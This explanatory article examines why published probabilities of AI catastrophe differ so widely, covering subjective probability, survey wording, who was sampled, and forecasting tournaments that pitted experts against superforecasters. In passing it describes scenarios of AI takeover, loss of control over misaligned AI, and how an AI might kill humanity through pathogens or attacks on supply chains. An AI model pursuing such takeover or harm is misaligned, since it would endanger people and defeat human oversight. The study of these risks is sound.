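# Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe do not converge

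## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause a disaster larger than any technology has caused so far. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for general readers, describes two broad routes to such a disaster. People could use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to develop a pathogen, or they could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from human goals. Some of those who build or study AI have estimated the chance of such a disaster, often called p(doom) after the mathematical notation for a probability. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his estimate at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers AI doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

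### A number for a degree of belief

Expert estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that measure how strongly a particular person expects an event. A 10% chance of AI catastrophe is always some person's estimate. Experts did not get these figures by counting earlier AI catastrophes, since there have been none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) contrasts subjective probability with physical probability, which doesn't depend on what anybody believes. For example, a radium atom has a physical probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

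The classic way to measure someone's degree of belief is by the price they would put on a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. If someone would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at $10, their probability for the event is 10%. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if the world ends, so philosophers ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not anyone trades.

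A person's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance cannot give 5% to "extinction or permanent loss of control", because the second event includes the first. An opponent who bet against them at those odds could make money whatever happened. Orthodox Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, require only this consistency and a rule for revising beliefs when new evidence comes in, so one person can hold 0.01% and another 50% for the same event without either breaking a rule.

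A probability of AI catastrophe differs from a 10% chance that a driver will have an accident next year. An insurer gets the driver's figure from the records of similar drivers, an example from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of p(doom) figures. The similar drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate. The insurer might start with everyone who drives in the same city and then narrow the class by age and type of car. Another insurer with different records might estimate 8% or 12%, which is close enough for the business to work. An insurer with ten thousand such customers will find out within a year whether about a thousand of them crashed.

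A forecast of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is hard to test because the event will happen once or not at all. If the century passes safely, that outcome will fit a forecast of 1% only slightly better than a forecast of 10%. Betting does not keep forecasters accurate either. A reader who replied to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post against the term, observed that bold predictions about sport or insurable events are easy to test with money, but people who think everyone else underrates doom do not expect to be around to collect if they are right.

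### Three ways to justify a probability

The essay on unreliable probabilities lists three ways a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic, one of which is to count past cases. This works best when the past cases resemble the new one, as with coin tosses and, a little less well, car accidents. It is harder in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which was a real possibility in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each of these classes has its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023) writes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that all the relevant evidence together determines the right class, but it is unclear which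 evidence is relevant until one already has some probabilities.

A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a model that both sides trust. For example, we can work out that a fair die lands on an even number half the time without rolling it. Among threats to humanity, the standard example is an asteroid impact, where the deduction relies partly on counting. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and use them to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They then extend this relation to impacts larger than any on record, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. With AI, the unknowns concern how technology will progress and how governments will behave, and nobody has a comparable model of these.

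An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is a personal judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. Each person combines hunches about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align (make it pursue what people intend), how well governments will cope and what might go wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has put the probability at 10% to 20%, and has also told CNN that people who give such figures are reporting a gut feeling.

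*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and denies that judgment is a separate justification. It argues that an intuition has to rest on past cases or on some model of the world, and that calling it judgment merely lets the forecaster avoid saying which. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, defends the numbers in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger says that anyone who debates AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk, usually without stating it, and that a stated number at least lets others see where they differ. He adds that experts and forecasters "might both be wrong". The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a probability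 can be a poor measurement of the world and still a good record of what somebody thinks. One needs that record to find out why people disagree.

### Which catastrophe?

Two people who compare their p(doom) may be answering different questions. "Doom" can mean mass death, human extinction, an irreversible collapse, or a world in which people live on while AI runs it. The Forecasting Research Institute defined the first three in two projects. One was a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity; Hadshar and the institute wrote up its results on AI. The other was a smaller study in 2023, in which people with opposed views of AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the fourth meaning, a world run by AI.

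| Outcome | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Hadshar |
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | Hadshar |
| Unrecoverable collapse | For at least a million years, starting before 2100, world output stays under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays under 1 million | Rosenberg and colleagues |
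| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilization and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people survive and prosper | Sienicki and Sienicki |

A global catastrophe in this sense would kill more than 800 million people but could still leave most of humanity alive to rebuild. Extinction is much harder to argue for, because people live in very different circumstances across the planet and the argument has to explain, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, but only 3% to extinction. Disempowerment need not involve a disaster at all, since it could result from a long series of convenient decisions to delegate, each reversible at the time. Someone may well consider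 disempowerment likely and extinction close to impossible, which is why *Taboo P(doom)*, another forum post, objects to treating them as a single quantity.

Some surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) later put the same wording to 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A researcher who answers 10% might assign nine of those percentage points to disempowerment, or none. Rosenberg and colleagues, by contrast, limited "existential catastrophe" to extinction and unrecoverable collapse in their 2023 study. They asked separately when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and noted that not every participant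 would see this as bad. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" more broadly than either survey's wording, for any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Everyday usage is also unsettled. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it came from a forum where people use the term regularly.

Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. Some speakers mean by 2100, some mean within ten years, and some mean ever. A person who expects today's methods to stall and a later kind of AI to be dangerous can consistently give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI advances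 slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it advances rapidly. Most figures are also quoted without a stated assumption about how people will respond to the danger in the meantime, although strict regulation, for example, could change the estimate considerably.

### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament drew 169 participants from two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Domain experts know a particular risk. On AI, they can claim to understand how developers train the systems, how the systems fail and what the proposed safeguards can do. But they usually lack a record of graded predictions, and knowing a subject does not guarantee skill at forecasting it. Karger points to earlier tournaments in which ordinary people forecast as accurately as experts, or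 more accurately, in some domains.

Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts ranked among the most accurate in large tournaments. Those forecasts were mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within two years. Organizers rank forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If it rains, a forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

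Superforecasters claim to have a good method for forecasting, not to know more about AI than the experts do. They draw on many kinds of information, watch for their own biases and may be less prone to groupthink than people who share a profession. But a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 involves a technical subject, a distant date and an event unlike any in their record. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their accuracy carries over to any of these.

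### Odds, evidence and factors of ten

How evidence changes a belief is easiest to follow using odds. Odds are the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false, so 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1.

Take a car that will not start. The owner replaced the battery not long ago and gives a flat battery only 20%. Her neighbor, who has seen a lot of cars fail on cold mornings, gives it 50%. They try the headlights, which glow faintly. Suppose that headlights do this in 90% of cases when the battery is flat and in 10% of cases when something else is wrong. Faint headlights are then nine times as probable if the battery is flat as if it is not, and this 9 is the likelihood ratio of the clue. To update, each of them multiplies the old odds by it:

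new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The owner's odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. The neighbor's go from 1:1 to 9:1, which is 90%. They started 30 percentage points apart and are now 21 apart. A second, independent clue of the same strength would bring them to 95% and 99%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of four, but either of them would now buy a battery. All of this requires them to agree about the clue. If the neighbor believed that this car's headlights were always faint, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50%, while the owner would still rise to 69%.

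The arithmetic also explains why researchers measure gaps between small probabilities in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude. Moving from 0.1% to 1% shifts the odds from 1:999 to 1:99, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 10. Moving from 1% to 10% takes a ratio of 11. The second step is ten times as big in percentage points, but the two steps require almost equally strong evidence. A 1% chance of losing everything is also ten times as bad as a 0.1% chance. The two camps in the 2023 study began at medians of 25% and 0.1%, a gap that Karger describes as 250-fold and that "25 points" understates.

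An answer of exactly 0% cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale, so Kauk, charting the replies of 1,321 AI researchers, had to draw the zeros along the bottom edge. If someone means 0% literally, no evidence can raise their estimate under Bayes' rule, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Very small figures also deserve some caution because, as Karger concedes, researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of improbable events well.

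Informed people who pool their evidence usually end up closer together, as the owner and the neighbor did. Another person's opinion can itself be evidence. Someone who hears a trusted weather forecaster put the chance of rain at 10% will often just adopt that number. Similarly, an expert who learns that a proven forecaster rates the same danger ten times lower would seem to have reason to lower their estimate a little, and the forecaster would seem to have reason to raise theirs. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with rewards for good arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's view. They call this result puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence by the rule above.

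## How far apart are the published estimates, and how much is due to how people were asked?

The two sides of the 2022 tournament answered identical questions, but most published estimates of AI risk have less in common. Some come from surveys of thousands of researchers, others from a single social media post.

### The estimates side by side

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but has not published the results. In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the 2024 answers, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its closing date to wait for them.

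A much smaller poll took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity. The 59 respondents who agreed to publication gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not mention AI, so their answers also cover nuclear war and every other cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a 2023 study that brought opposed camps together. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

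Some individual estimates have made the news. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates the decade as "by 2030", which shortens the period by more than half. A month later Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave an estimate for a broader outcome over a shorter period. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as giving "maybe 20%" for misaligned AI stopping people from going about life normally within a year, because they were dead or enslaved or because of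 collateral damage such as a major war.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median, or own estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Mostly from 0.1% to near certainty |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Highest answer about 100 billion times the lowest above zero |
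| 2023 | Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% | Recruited for high estimates |
| 2023 | Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% | Recruited for low estimates |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI authors in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
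| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI-related death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | Not in the published summary |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI-related death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% | Not in the published summary |
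| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | – |
| October 2026 | Alex Turner | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three | – |
| November 2026 | Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life | One year | About 20% | – |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven well-known people's estimates of the probability of doom, mostly without specifying what each person meant by doom or by when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, puts it above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts it above 80%. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives 50%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives 46%. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives 20%, and Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives 10%. Yann LeCun gives the lowest estimate, less than 0.01%.

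LeCun's entry is somewhat doubtful because he has declined to give an exact number. He has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. This remark can be read as "less than 0.01%", but another reader used the actual frequency of large impacts and arrived at less than one in a million. These two limits, neither of which LeCun stated, differ by a factor of a hundred.

Estimates within a group can differ far more than the medians of two groups do. Among the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, excluding those who answered exactly zero, 5% put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and another 5% put it at 37% or more. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk, once drew incredulous comments online for putting the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. That estimate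 would not have placed him among the most skeptical tenth of the superforecasters.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a planned three-year series of surveys, in June 2025 (*Introducing LEAP*). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

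Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves. Where they differed, experts tended to expect somewhat more progress. Experts disagreed more with each other. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

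In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios were 0.08% and 1% by 2030, 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. The rapid estimate was therefore about twelve times the slow one for 2030 and five times for the two later dates.

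Panelists who gave high estimates and those who gave low ones agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to provoke protective laws first.

The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI advances rapidly. The institute also computed each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was 67% if AI advances rapidly and roughly 30% if it advances slowly. These ratios depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks of their own.

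Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster before the end of 2050, though superforecasters were more pessimistic. The disaster was defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming that one occurs, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it happens by 2035.

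Both groups also gave a median 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

Assumptions about the pace of AI progress changed forecasts of ordinary harms less than forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert expected reported US losses from cybercrime to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of only 52%. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. When not asked to assume rapid progress, experts and superforecasters expected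 the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for the experts and no range within either group, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 2022 gap has narrowed. Close agreement about 50 deaths does not show that it has, because the groups could still disagree about 800 million deaths.

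### Changing the outcome

The LEAP experts' estimates depended heavily on how severe the disaster had to be. Their median probability by 2050 was 62% for the smaller disaster and between 1% and 5% for the global catastrophe. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the experts' view of AI disaster.

Estimates are also harder to compare when a study counts several different outcomes as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to weapons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated 18 of the 24 as more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. Those probabilities are much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030 in the rapid future, but the study defined a catastrophe as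 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

Even one person can fairly be quoted with very different estimates, depending on whether the question is about AI takeover or human extinction. Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction in about one case in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for extinction, and Greenblatt's figure includes extinctions that take up to 300 years after the takeover.

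The summit respondents were asked the same question but did not all interpret it the same way, so their median of 25% combines answers to several different questions. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's remained.

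### Changing the words

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question, so the groups should have differed only by chance. The basic version asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only to 14.4%. Either the researchers thought that nearly all the risk lies in this century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

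The remaining version, which named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, had a median of 10%. This is odd because loss of control is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, yet respondents as a group gave it twice the probability of the broader event. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause may have helped respondents imagine the event.

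In another question, each researcher divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. The survey's leader, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, takes the similarity of the answers as a sign that the result is robust. A trader on Manifold suggests instead that people type 5% as a placeholder for "small but non-negligible". Both explanations fit the data. Rewording the question within this format changed the median by a factor of two at most.

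Changing the question format can shift estimates much more. For its research on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, researchers gave respondents from the same sample the odds of some improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is a 600,000-fold drop for AI.

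In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to guess closer to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a classic experiment, people gave higher guesses for the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number. The lightning example and the lottery-like phrase "1 in X" could lower answers, but percentages could also raise them, because people rarely see percentages below 1% in daily life and usually switch to odds for anything rarer. The experiment that produced the drop changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

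It also can't show which answer is better. One reason to distrust the higher figures is what titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think it overconfident to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. But the lower figures could equally come from people who read "1 in X" as a request for a very large number.

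AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its survey of researchers. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts at tiny numbers, and those who had thought a great deal about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. These points have some force for researchers but less for the public, whose beliefs seem to correspond only very loosely to any number. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when YouGov polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025, using words instead of numbers, 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

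Nobody has published results of the "1 in X" test for the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who gave their headline estimates as percentages. Anchoring may also have affected their estimates. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' final median for AI extinction was 3%. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that others had treated a well-known 10% estimate as the "doomer" position and did not want to exceed it. But superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%, so anchoring could explain the gap only if it affected experts more strongly. This is possible, since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test it.

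### A percentage of panelists

A question's wording can also mislead the researchers who wrote it. The first version of the LEAP white paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal explained why it matters.

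Take an expert who really does give rapid progress a 23% chance. Suppose she expects 85% of the panelists to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 20% to choose it even if progress has been slower. LEAP grades these forecasts by squared error, under which the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

She should answer 35%, although she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If LEAP graded by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. An expert who has the same expectations about the panel but answers 23% would give rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

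Hardly anyone would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. Some panelists probably gave the probability of the scenario while others gave the share of the panel, and no one can now tell which answers are which.

The institute corrected its text but defended the question on the grounds that researchers can grade a forecast about panelists in 2030, while people may still argue then about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger added that the question separates one stubborn expert's opinion from the panel's, and that the white paper's main findings do not depend on it. titotal accepted much of this and proposed asking for both numbers, the scenario's probability and the panel's verdict.

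Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, which Bouchard then considered very unlikely by 2030. If the slowest option describes a lot of progress, it may bias all the answers upward.

The error has a limited effect on the catastrophe estimates, because each median in Wave 9 already assumes a scenario. It matters only when combining the medians into a single figure. If we ignore the moderate scenario, the experts' medians of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress combine to about 3.8% with a 23% chance of rapid progress, and about 2.4% with a 5% chance.

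### Who answers

Some of the highest estimates come from self-selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median audience member gave an answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Some of the gap may be due to slightly different wording and to the audience picking from ranges instead of typing a number, but people who attend an event on AI risk are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar group, mostly junior AI professionals who had volunteered to forecast. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%.

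The summit's 59 leaders are an even clearer case, because someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger rarely makes a career of preventing it. One safety researcher objected that the organizers invite people partly because they agree with a certain cluster of ideas, which he guessed represents 30% of thinking about AI safety. The leaders' 25% estimate is a good measure of opinion within that community, but not among AI experts as a whole.

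The AI Impacts survey has the opposite design. The organizers wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, offered $50, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied, which is not unusual for a large mailing. Roughly 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few skeptics quit over the questions about extinction.

Another possible source of bias is the 85% who never replied. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Having too few women would tend to make the results more extreme, while having too few people who studied in Asia would tend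 to lower the risk estimates.

A better check is to look only at researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the figure does not come from an influx of worried activists. It could still be too high if the researchers who did not respond were less worried than those who did, and no check on respondents can rule this out.

The tournament compared experts with superforecasters, but its expert median partly reflects where the organizers found the experts. Among the domain experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many people in it regard AI as a leading threat. Where the experts were found matters whether they went to meetups because they were worried about AI or became worried there.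 LEAP recruited mainly by citations, jobs and policy influence, and its median expert still gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe in the rapid future, close to the 12% given by the tournament's AI experts, but only 2% in the slow future.

### The gap on identical questions

Both groups in the tournament had the same question wording, format, deadlines and background material, so these cannot explain the gap between them. Their medians differed by a factor of about eight for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and by a factor of between five and six for a global catastrophe, where the superforecasters' median was 2.13%. The gap was much larger for earlier dates. The medians for extinction differed by a factor of 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, although both 2030 medians were tiny.

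The 2023 collaboration also asked both sides the same question, and their medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 170. This gap is larger than the tournament's factor of eight mostly because the organizers looked for people who disagreed, so it shows how far apart informed people can be. The tournament's figure is a better guide to the gap between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster, though even that may be too large if experts from outside the effective altruism community would have given lower estimates.

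Different expectations about AI progress could account for much of what remains. For a global catastrophe by 2100, the LEAP experts' medians of 2% and 10% are almost as far apart as the two groups' 2.13% and 12% in 2022. These were different people answering four years apart, so the match may be a coincidence. In a follow-up survey by the tournament's organizers, superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if they assumed that AI with roughly human-level general abilities arrives by 2070. The assumption more than quadrupled their estimate, but it was still only a third of what the experts had given without it.

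## What happened when the two sides argued for months?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covered many threats to humanity and rewarded participants for persuading each other. Hardly anyone changed their mind, so in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to argue about AI alone.

### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock's research team designed the tournament. The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited superforecasters and subject experts to work in teams and write explanations that would persuade others. It listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main topics, with forecasts ranging from less than three years ahead to more than thirty.

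The tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses the two numbers, but it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right. The experts came from several fields. Only about 30 forecast AI risk as AI experts, and every median for that group is based on their forecasts.

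In the first of four stages, participants made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, which the organizers later merged so that the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's written case and could revise its forecasts again.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores, though they may or may not have been the best at predicting the future. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

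Months of argument did not close the gap on AI. The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

### Was AI a special case?

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every threat. Measuring in percentage points, the institute found the widest gap on AI and the narrowest on nuclear war. Measured as a ratio, however, the gap on extinction from nuclear war is almost as wide as the gap on AI. A reader of the announcement pointed out that domain experts put the nuclear risk at 0.55%, against 0.074% for superforecasters. These estimates differ by a factor of 7.4, compared with 7.9 for AI. People have studied nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so it is hard to attribute the similar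 gaps to anything peculiar to AI.

AI stands out more as a source of disagreement when the question is about a global catastrophe. The two sides' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI, 12% and 2.13%, differ by a factor of between five and six, while their medians for a catastrophe from any cause, 20% and 9%, differ by a factor of about two.

The superforecasters took AI seriously too. They thought it was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but about half as likely to cause a global catastrophe (2.13% against 4%). When both groups divided imaginary budgets among the threats, each gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only once, after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats.

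Their medians for biological threats were 1.8% for a global catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. These figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. Participants never spent months arguing about that risk, so we don't know whether they would have converged.

### What the teams argued about

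When discussing AI, the teams mostly argued about whether systems would become advanced enough in time and whether they would have any practical way to kill everyone. People with low estimates said that millions live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. People with high estimates listed pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

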